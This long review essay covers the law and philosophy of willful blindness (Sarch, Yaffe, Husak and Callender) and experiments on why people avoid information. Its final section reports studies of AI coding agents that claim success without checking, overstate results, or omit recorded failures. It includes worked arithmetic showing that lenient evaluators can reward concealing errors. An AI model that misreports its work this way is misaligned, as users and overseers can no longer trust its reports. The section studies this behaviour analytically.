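Whether it was bad of the car executive not to investigate depends partly on his reasons. These can be either the considerations that moved him, which are his motives, or the considerations that counted against an investigation. The theory in Sarch's book needs only the second kind. Suppose the executive knew that the investigators would have to read his employees' private messages, and that the law treats this as a reason not to investigate. This reason would reduce his blame even if he thought only about the new headquarters. Sarch's theory resembles Hellman's test, except that a reason too weak to justify the executive's ignorance can still reduce his blame.

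Webster notes that Sarch once thought motives affected culpability but says in the book that he has changed his mind.

The word "deliberately" could also make motive relevant again, because a person who deliberately fails to investigate usually aims to stay ignorant. Sarch favours a wider reading, on which the person need only be practically certain that he will stay ignorant, whatever his aim. Unlike Husak and Callender, Sarch can therefore count the courier who stays in his seat because of the rain as willfully ignorant, if the courier knows that he will not find out what is in the compartment.

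A theory that ignores motive has trouble explaining the case of Patty, the overly trusting parent. Sarch thinks she is less culpable than a knowing helper, and the obvious explanation is that she acts out of love for her son. Without that motive, the theory needs a legal reason that makes her less culpable, such as the value of trust within a family. But that reason would apply equally to a mother in the same position who thinks only of how to avoid prosecution. And if the law does not recognise family trust as a reason, Patty's failure to look is as bad as if she had been lazy. A court might accept either result for the sake of a simple rule, but neither fits the reaction that made her case persuasive.

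Webster's more general objection is that motives rarely matter when a court decides guilt but do affect sentences, and a proportionate sentence should reflect how culpable the offender was. Sarch argues that legislatures should define crimes in broad terms that do not mention motive. Webster accepts that there may be good reasons for this but asks why culpability should follow the definitions. We could instead say that motives do affect blame, and that courts have practical reasons to ignore them until sentencing. That would be less simple than a single theory of culpability, but it would let us say that the hateful thief is worse than Jane even though both are guilty of the same offence.

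Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* (2022) examines a view on which a person's culpability depends on how well he responds to reasons, including the reasons for which he acts. On this view, motives can make one person less culpable than another for the same act. Suppose two drivers deliberately run a red light, one because he is late to pick up a child from school and the other because he is late for a television rerun. Neither has a good enough reason, but the first driver undervalues other people's safety less, so he is less culpable.

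Antill applies the same reasoning to people who are ignorant because they did not inquire. In his example, two ship captains negligently fail to check whether their ships are seaworthy, one because he wants to collect his child on time and the other because he wants to watch television. The Model Penal Code treats them alike, but the second captain shows less regard for his passengers. Antill concludes that ignorant wrongdoers can be worse than those who act on purpose. He compares Derek Chauvin, whom a jury convicted of manslaughter for negligently causing George Floyd's death, with Jack Kevorkian, the doctor who helped terminally ill patients to die. Kevorkian intended the deaths, but only because he gave great weight to his patients' suffering. Antill expects that negligent or reckless killings will often be substantially more culpable than a typical purposeful killing.

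Sarch's thesis is consistent with this, because it compares two people who are alike in everything but knowledge. The captain who wants his television would be worse still if he knew that the ship leaked. But knowledge becomes a less useful standard for courts. If people who kill knowingly range from the merciful to the vicious, we learn little about how much to blame an ignorant captain by comparing him to a knowing captain with the same motives, unless we also know what those motives are.

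### Adding one failing to another

Blame for two different things may not add up to the blame for a third. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), the highest court of Massachusetts called it "illogical" to combine less culpable behaviour into something more culpable. Paul Robinson is more sympathetic, but he would combine only closely related offences, to avoid setting a precedent for combining offences whenever someone commits several.

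Sarch argues that not looking and then driving are parts of one course of conduct. Child finds three links between them in his book. The courier already plans to drive when he decides not to look. Both failings show disregard for the interests that the drug law protects. Because he does not look, he never gets the information that would have given him a reason to stop.

Child thinks the causal link is too easy to find, since one probably exists between any two things a person does. Requiring shared interests does more to prevent unfairness, because it keeps a court from adding a courier's tax fraud to his drug offence. The plan to drive matters most for connecting the failings, but Child complains that Sarch is inconsistent about it. Sarch sometimes requires the person to be "intending or planning" the later act, and elsewhere only to contemplate it.

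Even if the two failings belong together, we should not necessarily add them. Looking could have prevented 20 units of expected harm, and these are the same 20 units that the courier risks by driving. He puts nobody in greater danger than a courier with the same suspicion who cannot look because his compartment is welded shut. Sarch can reply that he measures disregard, not danger, and that someone who passes up two chances to spare other people shows more disregard than someone who had only one. That is plausible, but the disregard need not be twice as great. We think worse of a friend who ignores two messages asking for help with the same problem than of one who ignores a single message, but not necessarily twice as badly.

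Wieland asks only how bad each wrongdoer's motive was. This is simpler than Sarch's method of adding up failings, and it does not count the same harm twice. But the courier with the welded compartment may be just as greedy as the one who refused to look, so Wieland has to explain why the first courier is less blameworthy. Sarch can say that the first courier had no chance to look and so committed only one failing.

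Sarch also argues that Yaffe relies on addition without admitting it. Yaffe proves that the courier who refuses a free look has the same limit on his *s*, the weight he gives to others' interests, as the courier who knows. According to Sarch, the proof does not explain what makes the two equally culpable. The courier has to refuse to look and then drive, because one who refuses and then turns down the job has done nothing as bad. Sarch concludes that the two failings probably combine in Yaffe's account as they do in his own.

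Yaffe does need both facts, but he does not need to add them. If we know that a man turned down a job at $50,000 and took one at $60,000, we can work out roughly what he wants to earn without adding the two figures. In the same way, Yaffe uses the courier's two decisions as evidence about a single weight. The two methods also give different results. With a free check and a 20 percent suspicion, Yaffe's limit is the same as for a knowing courier, while the sum above comes to only 40 out of 100. Sarch may still be right that Yaffe has shown that the two couriers are equal without fully explaining why. But Yaffe could say that both are culpable because they give so little weight to other people, and that their decisions are only evidence of this.

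Philosophers have a related dispute about people who no longer suspect anything when they do harm. In Goodrich's *In Defense of Moderation* (2023), a lifeguard, Anne, slips out of her training for a smoke, knowing that she may miss something important. She misses the part about infants, and later performs the wrong kind of CPR on a drowning infant she has pulled from a pool. The infant dies. Some philosophers blame Anne only for slipping out, since she did her best to save the child. Others also blame her to some degree for the failed rescue, and then have to explain why the earlier act makes her blameworthy for the later one. Sarch does not need to explain this, because the courier still suspects marijuana when he drives off, so both of his acts are culpable in their own right.

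Goodrich's solution suggests another way to do without a sum. He holds that a person who does wrong is culpable unless he has an excuse, and that his motives affect whether he has one. For the courier, we would start with the full blame for carrying marijuana and ask how much of it his ignorance excuses. Ignorance is a fair partial excuse for a courier who could not open the compartment, but a much poorer one, or perhaps none at all, for a courier who could have. The philosopher David Enoch argues similarly that someone who deliberately stayed ignorant should not be allowed to deny that he knew, an argument Webster says Sarch passes over. Neither approach can produce a total of 180, because losing an excuse never makes a person more culpable than he would have been with knowledge.

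Child has a different objection, which would hold even if the sums were right. Sarch allows one state of mind to substitute for another only when they match in both type and degree of culpability. He therefore denies that any form of ignorance can substitute for purpose, since someone who aims at a harm is committed to it in a way that an ignorant person is not. Child thinks that knowledge and ignorance also differ in type. A person who avoids deciding whether to break the law has not chosen to break it, and he may be deceiving himself in a way that the knowing wrongdoer is not. Child would rather create new offences that cover both the failure to inquire and the later act. He accepts that many willfully ignorant people are about as culpable as those who know, so he and Sarch disagree mostly about which offence to convict them of.

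### People who never decided to stay ignorant

If adding up blame can make one deliberate failure to inquire equivalent to knowledge, several lesser failures together might be equivalent too. Sarch (2017) argues in *Beyond Willful Ignorance* that courts' own appeal to equal culpability already commits them to treating people as knowing if they are just as culpable as those who know, even if they never chose to stay ignorant.

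He has in mind people who are reckless about their own ignorance. Imagine an accountant who notices in spring that a client's invoices do not match. She puts them aside for later, although she realises she has taken on so much work that she may never get to them. In summer the same thing happens. In autumn she signs the client's accounts, still suspecting fraud, and the client is indeed a fraudster. She never decided not to find out, so she is not willfully ignorant. But she twice knowingly ran an unjustified risk of staying ignorant, and then she also risked helping with a fraud.

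Under Sarch's Iterated Reckless Ignorance Principle, a court could treat her as if she had known, provided she was culpable enough. Child explains that the person must have recklessly breached the duty to inquire at least twice before acting. His example is professionals who organise their work so that they are less likely to notice problems at several stages of checking.

Sarch argues on practical grounds that the criminal law has too few tools against lawyers, accountants and other professionals who profit from not noticing their clients' frauds. A lawyer who refuses a letter in front of witnesses risks a finding of willful blindness, while one who lets his letters pile up unread gets the same benefit with less risk. When Sarch wrote the article, Congress was considering bills to make some form of knowledge the default requirement for federal crimes, which would have made the lack of tools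 matter more.

Sarch would keep the legal definition of willful ignorance and add a new rule for such people, rather than call them willfully ignorant. He prefers this mainly for clarity and thinks a wider definition would lead to the same results.

The argument from consistency works only if equal culpability is the real justification for the existing doctrine. If courts should instead follow Enoch and stop people from pleading ignorance they chose, the doctrine does not extend to the accountant, who did not choose hers. Webster criticises Sarch for starting from the courts' official rationale and setting such alternatives aside, and the argument from consistency depends on that decision. Concern about professionals' incentives would justify some rule against the accountant's behaviour, but not necessarily one that treats her as a knowing fraudster.

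It is also unclear how to count the failures. Child compares them with the crimes of repeat offenders, an analogy that Sarch uses, but crimes and convictions are easier to count than omissions. Suppose a courier drives for eight hours with a suspicious load and passes forty places where he could pull over and look. He might have failed to inquire once or forty times. If the answer is forty, almost any long drive could make him as culpable as someone who knows. Child sees the same problem in ordinary willful ignorance. If a person could stop and investigate at the moment of acting, there may be no separate earlier failure to add, and we risk treating recklessness as knowledge whenever a check was possible.

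Another weakness of the analogy with repeat offenders is that repetition can make an offender more culpable without turning his offence into a different one. A court may sentence a man more severely for his fifth theft than for his first, but it doesn't convict him of robbery.

The link between the failures is also weaker. The willfully ignorant courier already plans to drive when he decides not to look, whereas the accountant may have had no definite plan in spring to sign the accounts in autumn. Child observes that in cases like the accountant's, Sarch requires only that the person contemplated the later act. This weaker requirement makes the principle easier to apply, but it removes much of what justified treating the separate acts as one course of conduct.

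Suppose we ignore these problems and use the earlier figures. The accountant thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a fraud that would do 100 units of harm. Each time she puts the invoices aside, she thinks there is an even chance that she will never look at them. If we halve the blame for not looking, each lapse adds 10 units of blame, and signing the accounts adds 20. After two lapses her total is 40. She would need eight lapses to reach 100. Two breaches may therefore be the minimum for Sarch's principle, but they would seldom be enough.

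Most people would think very badly of her after eight lapses, but not necessarily because the blame for each lapse adds up. Each new set of odd invoices gives her more reason to suspect fraud, so by autumn she may think it 80 percent likely, and signing is then much more reckless than it would have been in spring. Someone who keeps meaning to look and never does may also have decided not to look, whatever she tells herself. A jury could take the pattern as evidence that she was willfully ignorant all along, and convict her without a new principle. Sarch's principle makes a difference only if she was just overworked and her suspicion never grew, and in that case it is hardest to believe that she is as bad as an accountant who knew.

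Sarch also considers people who are not fully aware of any risk. In his example, a host should realise that his salad dressing may contain traces of seafood, but because he dislikes a guest who is allergic to it, the danger slips his mind and he never checks. On Wieland's account, we could call this willful ignorance. Sarch calls it negligence and does not think it could ever amount to knowledge, but he argues that some especially bad cases of this general kind should count as recklessness. Child objects that serious crimes usually require at least recklessness, so this rule would make criminals of people who would otherwise have committed no crime. His examples are a teacher and a police officer who negligently fail to look into something when they could have interrupted violence. They may deserve to lose their jobs, but a court that treated them as reckless could hold them responsible for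 helping with the violence.

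## Experiments on why people stay ignorant and how others judge them

The philosophers' accounts depend partly on why people stay ignorant. Husak and Callender distinguish people who stay ignorant to have an excuse from those who are only lazy. Yaffe's core case involves someone who would stop if he knew, and so prefers not to look. Economists use a game to help estimate how many people behave like this, and psychologists have asked observers how much they blame such people.

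### A game with a hidden payoff

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) first had one player, the dictator, choose between two payment options, and an anonymous partner had to accept the result. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the partner $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When dictators could see all four amounts, only 26 percent chose A.

In the other version, the dictator sees only his own payments, which are still $6 for A and $5 for B. The partner's payments may be the same as before or swapped, so that A pays the partner $5 and B pays the partner $1. If they are swapped, A is better for both players. The dictator knows that one of these two arrangements applies but not which. He can find out for free by clicking a button, or he can choose without clicking.

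*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 percent of the dictators did not click, though anyone who would share in the first version seems to have every reason to, because he could then give up a dollar only when it helps his partner. Among all the dictators whose interests conflicted with their partner's, 63 percent now took the $6. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who share when everything is visible do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others".

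If both arrangements are equally likely, the partner gets $3 on average from either option, so a dictator who takes A without clicking does not expect to leave his partner worse off than if he took B. His only possible wrong is that he did not click. The game therefore isolates the failure to inquire better than the courier's case does, since the courier is already reckless when he drives on a suspicion.

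Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, in which the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what either. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 published studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 percent) stayed ignorant, though the rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent. They also cite null results from Norwegian samples and from some experiments on donations and trust.

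### Excuses and inattention

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variants of this game. Forty percent avoided information they could easily have obtained, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information automatically.

According to Big Think, the researchers considered two motives for staying ignorant. People might want an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. Or they might be inattentive or lazy and take the quickest option, even though they would have been generous if told the facts.

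In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Margarita Leib describe how they tried to distinguish ignorance that protects people's self-image from ignorance due to laziness or confusion. They compared people who had asked for the information with people who had received it without asking. If only laziness or confusion kept people from asking, those who asked should have been no more generous than those who hadn't needed to ask. But they were seven percentage points more likely to make the generous choice. Vu and Leib infer that people stay ignorant "at least partially" to protect themselves from their own judgment. They do not say how much of the ignorance each motive explains.

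The seven-point gap is weaker evidence of excuse-seeking than they suggest. A thoroughly selfish person would take the larger payment whatever he learned, so the information is useless to him and he may not bother to click. If selfish people click less often for this reason, those who do click will be more generous than average, even if nobody wants an excuse. But selfish people cannot explain the overall fall in generosity, because they would have taken the larger payment anyway. The fall must come from people who would have shared if told but did not click, and some of them may not have been paying attention.

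Better evidence comes from experiments that change what people can gain from ignorance. Grossman and Hua report that when ignorance is the default but no longer provides an excuse for selfishness, people readily click to reveal the information. Some participants have stayed ignorant when it cost them money, which laziness is unlikely to explain.

Inattention also contributes to ignorance. In an experiment by Grossman, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when they would see the payments unless they declined. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues greatly reduced ignorance just by putting the decisions about information and money on separate screens. Grossman and Hua think inattention, limited working memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. They also mention a few people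 who avoid the information to commit themselves to being generous.

The theory behind these studies is not precise enough to separate the motives. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) complain in *What's moral wiggle room?* that nobody had properly specified the theory and that researchers have understood its core concepts differently.

### What not clicking reveals

Simons's rationale for treating willful blindness as knowledge is that the person would most likely have gone ahead anyway, and these figures allow a rough check of that. According to Scientific American, 55 percent of participants shared when they received the information automatically. If 60 percent of people click and 62 percent of those share, then about 37 of every 100 people click and share. The other 18 who would share if informed must be among the 40 who do not click. So about 22 of those 40, slightly more than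 half, would have taken the money even if they had known.

This estimate assumes that people who click behave as they would have if someone had told them, and it combines averages that may come from different sets of studies. Vu and Leib also write that 60 percent of the ignorant took the larger payment at their partner's expense, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, courts could not assume that a person who refused to look would have gone ahead with full knowledge.

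The game is also close to Yaffe's core case, because clicking is free and always gives the right answer. A dictator who knowingly takes the $6 gains $1 and costs his partner $4, so his *s*, the weight he gives to his partner's interests, is below 0.25. The same is true of a dictator who doesn't click, because with a higher *s* he would do better to click and switch to B whenever that saved his partner $4.

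If everyone had a fixed *s* and no other concerns, though, the button would not make people less generous. People with an *s* above 0.25 would click it and share when their interests conflicted with their partner's, and everyone else would take the $6 in either version. The drop in generosity confirms that many people who refuse free information have some further reason for refusing.

Guilt could be that reason. Suppose a dictator's *s* is 0.20, and knowingly taking the $6 at his partner's expense would feel as bad to him as losing 50 cents. When he can see that their interests conflict, he shares, because sharing is worth 5 + 1, or 6, and taking the $6 is worth 6 + 0.20 − 0.50, or 5.70. When the partner's payments are hidden, he stays ignorant. Taking the $6 without clicking is worth 6 + 0.60, or 6.60, since he gives his partner $3 on average and feels no guilt. Clicking is worth 6.50, the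 average of 6 if their interests conflict and 7 if they don't.

This dictator is like the courier who leaves the compartment shut for fear of a penalty. He shares in the visible game only to spare himself the guilt, and his *s* must be below 0.25 however strong the guilt would be. The same limit applies to someone who sees the payments and takes the $6 without guilt. If many ignorant dictators are like him, Yaffe is right to give them little credit for the fact that they would have shared. Yaffe would have to be more lenient with those who were inattentive.

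The results give Husak and Callender only limited support. Some people do use ignorance as an excuse, but nobody could have caught the dictators in Larson and Capra's experiment, so the excuse must have been at least partly for themselves. Husak and Callender's deniability motive does not cover a person who only wants to avoid blaming himself. Other people's blame probably matters too, since Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which the presence of a third party who might inform or punish affected how many people stayed ignorant. But a motive-based account that covered only those who fear other people's blame would miss much of the excuse-seeking in the game.

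### The executive who did not read the study

Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023) studied how much responsibility people assign to someone who chose not to know, in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*. In their first experiment, 201 people each read four stories about chief executives who launch a profitable product that harms the environment. In one story, Taylor is deciding whether to sell a fertilizer with a little-known enzyme. A new study has found that the enzyme harms wildlife, and Taylor has read a report on the existing research.

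The story has four versions. In the first, the report does not mention the study, so Taylor is unintentionally ignorant. In the second, the report mentions the study but not what it found, and Taylor is willfully ignorant because he or she decides not to look it up. In the third, Taylor knows about the harm because the report describes it, and in the fourth, because Taylor looked up the study. In all four, Taylor approves the fertilizer and wildlife suffers.

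Participants rated Taylor's responsibility for the harm from 0 to 10. They also rated how likely Taylor had thought the harm was, and their ratings were higher for the willfully ignorant executive than for the unintentionally ignorant one. They might therefore have held him more responsible because they thought he had suspected harm more strongly.

The second experiment, with 395 new participants, tested this by stating the executive's beliefs outright. Executives who knew were certain of the harm, while ignorant ones thought there was either a 20 percent or a 50 percent chance of it. The published estimates work out at roughly these average ratings of responsibility:

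| How the executive came to know or not know | First experiment | Second experiment, with beliefs stated |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional ignorance | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Willful ignorance | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Unintentional knowledge | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Willful knowledge | 9.4 | 9.1 |

The extra blame for willful ignorance fell from about 1.7 points to 0.9 because the unintentionally ignorant executive's rating rose more than the willfully ignorant one's. The two experiments had different participants, so we should compare them cautiously, but the drop makes sense because an executive who launches a product despite a stated risk to wildlife is reckless even if he had no study to look up.

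The second experiment is therefore the better test of the equal culpability thesis. It resembles the comparison between the courier who could lift the latch and the one whose compartment was welded shut. Participants placed willful ignorance a little more than halfway from recklessness to knowledge. This result fits the view that refusing to look is a failing in itself, but not the unrestricted equal culpability thesis.

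Participants gave similar ratings whether the ignorant executive thought the chance of harm was 20 percent or 50 percent. On the simple version of Sarch's sum, the willfully ignorant executive's blame would have risen from 40 to 100. Yaffe's method predicts no change for him if looking up the study was no burden, but it predicts a change for the executive who had no study to look up. Neither account fits these ratings well. However, each participant saw only one of the two percentages, and might have rated them differently after seeing both.

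Participants in the second experiment also thought the willfully ignorant executive more likely to have launched the product even with full knowledge. In the third experiment, 194 people read only about ignorant executives, all of whom thought the chance of harm was 50 percent. This time participants learned whether the executive would still have launched the product if he had known of the harm. They rated executives who would have launched it about 1.2 points higher on responsibility than those who would have stopped. The gap between willful and unintentional ignorance remained for the executives who would have gone ahead, but it was about 0.6 points smaller than for the others.

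The higher scores for executives who would have gone ahead support the counterfactual approach that Sarch attributes to Luban. But participants applied it even to executives who were ignorant through no choice of their own, which is what Sarch and Simons object to.

The remaining gap is a problem for the approach. Two executives who would both have stopped differ only in that one passed up a chance to find out, and participants held him more responsible. Yaffe and Sarch can both explain this. The third experiment included no executive who knew, so we cannot tell whether participants would have held any of the ignorant ones as responsible as him.

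None of the stories stated why the executive had not read the study. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed he wanted deniability, or that he did not care enough to find out, but the experiments did not test either explanation. In their later review, Kirfel and colleagues describe experiments by Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz that are relevant to the second explanation. Observers blamed willfully ignorant people less when the information was hard to get. They also held ignorant people less responsible if they had shown a desire to know, and these ratings closely followed how much the observers thought the person cared about others. A reasons-based account would predict these results.

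### Whether ignorance deflects punishment

Rating someone costs the observer nothing, so it is useful to study actual punishment too. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, added a third player to the dictator game, who saw the dictator's decision and the resulting payments and could punish the dictator. When the outcome was unfair, third players punished willfully ignorant dictators less than those who had looked and then chosen the same outcome.

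When the outcome was not unfair, participants punished the ignorant dictators *more* than those who had looked, according to the 2013 working paper. The two results are compatible, because a dictator who did not look is better than one who knowingly took his partner's money but worse than one who made sure that he was not doing so.

This experiment helps explain why people would want deniability, since ignorance reduced the punishment for an unfair outcome. It does not show that wanting deniability makes a person as bad as someone who knows. If the third players suspected the ignorant dictators of preparing an excuse, they still partly accepted it. The punishment after a fair outcome fits Sarch's account better, because he treats the failure to inquire as blameworthy in its own right. But if a courier's car turned out to contain no drugs, Sarch would not let a court convict the courier of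 knowingly carrying them.

### Jurors

Much less is known about how jurors apply instructions on willful blindness. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) reports experiments on how people attribute states of mind and on the effect of legal instructions. It discusses the "puzzling impotency" of the instruction about knowledge and leaves willful blindness for future research. Simons was still calling for that research four years later in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*.

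*Why blame the ostrich?* (Kirfel and Hannikainen 2023) comes closest to filling the gap, with two experiments modelled on *Jewell*. Their defendant transports a suitcase he deliberately avoids inspecting. Participants thought his willful ignorance partly satisfied the requirement of *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind, but less fully than knowledge.

They considered his ignorance incriminating as long as he suspected that he was involved in a crime, even if the suspicion was unreasonable or false. This standard is broader than Husak and Callender's definition, which excludes the paranoid traveller. It also goes beyond the law of drug possession, since a man whose suitcase contains only clothes possesses no drugs. Jurors with these intuitions may convict people on too weak a suspicion if they pay little attention to the Ninth Circuit's high-probability requirement.

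Judgments of guilt were also related to a low opinion of the defendant's character. Kirfel and colleagues report that participants expected a willfully ignorant defendant to steal if given the chance to divide some money, and an unsuspecting one to share it fairly. Yaffe similarly infers a low *s* from a refusal to look, but the participants drew a much bolder inference and ignored his principle of lenity.

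### From what people think to what they deserve

Even if these experiments all agreed, they would not settle whether the equal culpability thesis is true. The thesis requires comparing people who differ only in what they know. Observers rarely make that comparison because they fill in details the story leaves out, such as how suspicious the person was and whether he would have stopped had he known. Their judgments may be right about most people who refuse to look without showing how blameworthy an atypical one is.

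Participants also answered different questions. Some judged whether an executive was responsible for dead wildlife, which is not quite the same as judging how much blame he deserves. Neither judgment addresses Kennedy's objection about who may broaden a statute.

More fundamentally, most people could be wrong. The participants who blamed an unintentionally ignorant executive for what he would have done may have been judging his character when they should have been judging his act. Sarch argues that courts should not judge character in this way, and repeating the experiment with a larger sample would not answer his argument. Likewise, if the third players in Bartling and colleagues' experiment had punished ignorant and knowing dictators equally, a philosopher who thinks that uncertainty mitigates blame could have said that they were too harsh.

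Philosophers cannot ignore the results, though, because they rely on such judgments themselves. Sarch expects readers to share his verdicts on Patty, the overly trusting parent, and Joe, who forgot his campfire. If most people disagreed, he would need to explain why his own reaction was more reliable. Given the ratings, defenders of full equality between willful ignorance and knowledge probably cannot rely on common sense alone. The ratings also give a legislature some reason to consider Husak and Callender's lesser offence of failing to inspect.

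## What is known about AI agents that report unchecked work

An AI agent makes an unchecked report when it says its work is finished or correct without running a check it could have run. A coding agent does this when it reports that tests pass without running any. To compare this agent with a courier who leaves the compartment shut, we need to know what it did before it wrote the report, because agents can arrive at the same false statement in at least four ways.

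An agent that reports unchecked work may never have considered checking it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program gave errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" when the program needs them. But the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server. Starting the server once would have exposed the problem. The agent may have assumed its code was right, but Yang and colleagues did not record whether it had thought of testing it.

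An agent may also decide to skip a check. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) let language models choose whether to read a safety report before launching a system. OpenAI's o3 launched without reading it about half the time, and nearly always explained the choice by weighing the expected gains against the drawbacks.

An agent may also skip the check after a warning sign. When the instructions gave a 70 percent chance of a problem, o3 still skipped the report in 47 percent of runs. In coding, the warning might be an error message that the agent sees while building the program but does not investigate.

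Finally, an agent may run the check and leave out the result. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents have to build, edit or improve other AI agents. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four drops in performance that it had recorded for the version it delivered.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had obtained the results, so it was not ignorant of them. It resembles a courier who has seen the marijuana and denies it. If the results had dropped out of the text the model was working from, it is more like someone who has forgotten. An agent that never ran the check lacks the incriminating fact, whatever its reason for not running it.

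### How often agents claim more than they have established

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the agents' records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 percent), and 100 of those contained two or more.

Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it went further than the records supported. An agent that skipped the tests and happened to be right could therefore pass, so this figure is not the rate of unchecked reports.

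Some agents that gave unfaithful reports had also run checks, but the checks were inconclusive. One tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and reported that it "should start normally", but it hung when the user tried it. Another filtered a code checker's output to show only the line with the number of files checked, and reported "All clean". Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69 percent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

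Other studies measure how often agents report failed work as a success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents designed to explicitly signal completion claimed success in 76 percent of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. In *DeployBench* (2026), agents had to get the software from research papers running. Of the 102 failed runs that agents ended themselves, before reaching a limit on time or steps, they reported success in 60 and partial success in another 32. The checks they ran before stopping were often inadequate, and some agents only imported the code or tried a toy example.

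*AgentSWE* includes a similar comparison for agents that a coding agent has edited. In 13 of 33 runs, the edited agent made at least one claim about its own actions that the logs or files contradicted.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten agents working through a computer's command line almost always tried to verify a complete solution. Many errors survived these checks, and when a check correctly exposed an error, the agents repaired it in only 49 percent of cases. If an agent leaves such an error unrepaired and reports success, it is hiding an error it has found.

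| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports by coding agents | 37% contained a false or unsupported claim |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Failures by agents that signal completion | 76% were false claims of success |
| *DeployBench* | Failed runs that the agent itself ended | 59% ended in a report of success |
| *AgentSWE* | Runs that delivered an edited agent | 39% contained a contradicted claim |
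| *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* | Complete solutions by terminal agents | 99.5% led to an attempt at verification |

These percentages have different denominators. For example, an agent that fails one task in ten and reports three-quarters of its failures as successes makes only 7.5 false reports per hundred tasks. The last row also counts even poor attempts to verify, so it is compatible with many of the false reports in the other rows.

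Some tests found very little dishonesty. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave fourteen combinations of model and software small coding jobs, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished. In twelve runs, most combinations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The same project compares final messages with command logs to count how often an agent claims that the tests pass without having run any, which is the case we began with.

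*Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, tasks it could not complete because one test contradicted the others. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate of hiding failures could still be as high as about 8 percent.

Agents are usually right when they admit a failure, and users can trust these admissions more than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, and all nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete.

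Developers' own tests, published in system cards and reviewed by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, show honesty improving in some respects and worsening in others. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic's model of that name became more honest, especially when working as an agent. *GPT 5.5* reports that OpenAI's model was much less prone to present partial answers as complete or invent the results of tools, but gave more overconfident answers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Such omissions are concealment rather than ignorance if the models knew of the obstacles.

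### Why an agent might skip a check

Training may reward reports that look successful. Developers often train a model to behave in ways that score highly with an evaluator, which may itself be a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that language-model evaluators treat confident closing language as evidence that an agent has completed its task. Yang and colleagues warn that training on such scores may reinforce false claims. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that was supposed to predict the output of tools learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate. They also cite a test in which the evaluator was harder to fool. A fixed, persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1 percent of the time.

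Such scoring could discourage an agent from checking its work. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 point for each report of success it accepts and 0 for anything else, and that it accepts all true reports and 60 percent of false ones. An agent that gets 80 percent of its tasks right at the first attempt and always reports success without checking scores 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.60), or 0.92 points on average. If it instead runs a perfect check that requires no extra resources, repairs half of its errors, as the terminal agents did, and admits the rest, it averages slightly less, 0.80 + 0.10, or 0.90 points.

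A better evaluator reverses the result. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in reports, it missed 40 percent of them. If the evaluator accepted false reports at that rate, reporting without a check would earn only 0.88. Their own detector, which guided the same model with their classification of errors, missed 13 percent.

With the original evaluator, however, the agent does best if it checks its work, repairs what it can and hides the remaining errors. That strategy scores 0.90 + (0.10 × 0.60) = 0.96, so this kind of scoring favours concealment even more than ignorance. Ignorance becomes the better strategy if the evaluator also reads the agent's log and rejects any report that contradicts it, because a test the agent never ran leaves no failing result in the log. Whether real training has this effect is unknown.

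Checks also take time and computation. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents write programs that verify other agents' work, with a single budget for exploring the task and testing their own program. Most of the high-effort runs on two kinds of task used up this budget. Eight programs for banking and retail tasks never fully passed a test on a case they should have accepted. The agents acknowledged this in their final messages, so the user could decide whether to rely on the unchecked work.

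An agent that underestimates its error rate will see little point in checking its work. The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that agents falsely report success more often on easier tasks, where they claim completion after minimal exploration. Overconfidence would explain this, but the agents might instead have no estimate of their error rate and stop as soon as the work looks finished.

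Some models check their work too much. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic listed unproductive self-verification among the weaknesses of Claude Opus 5 in biology.

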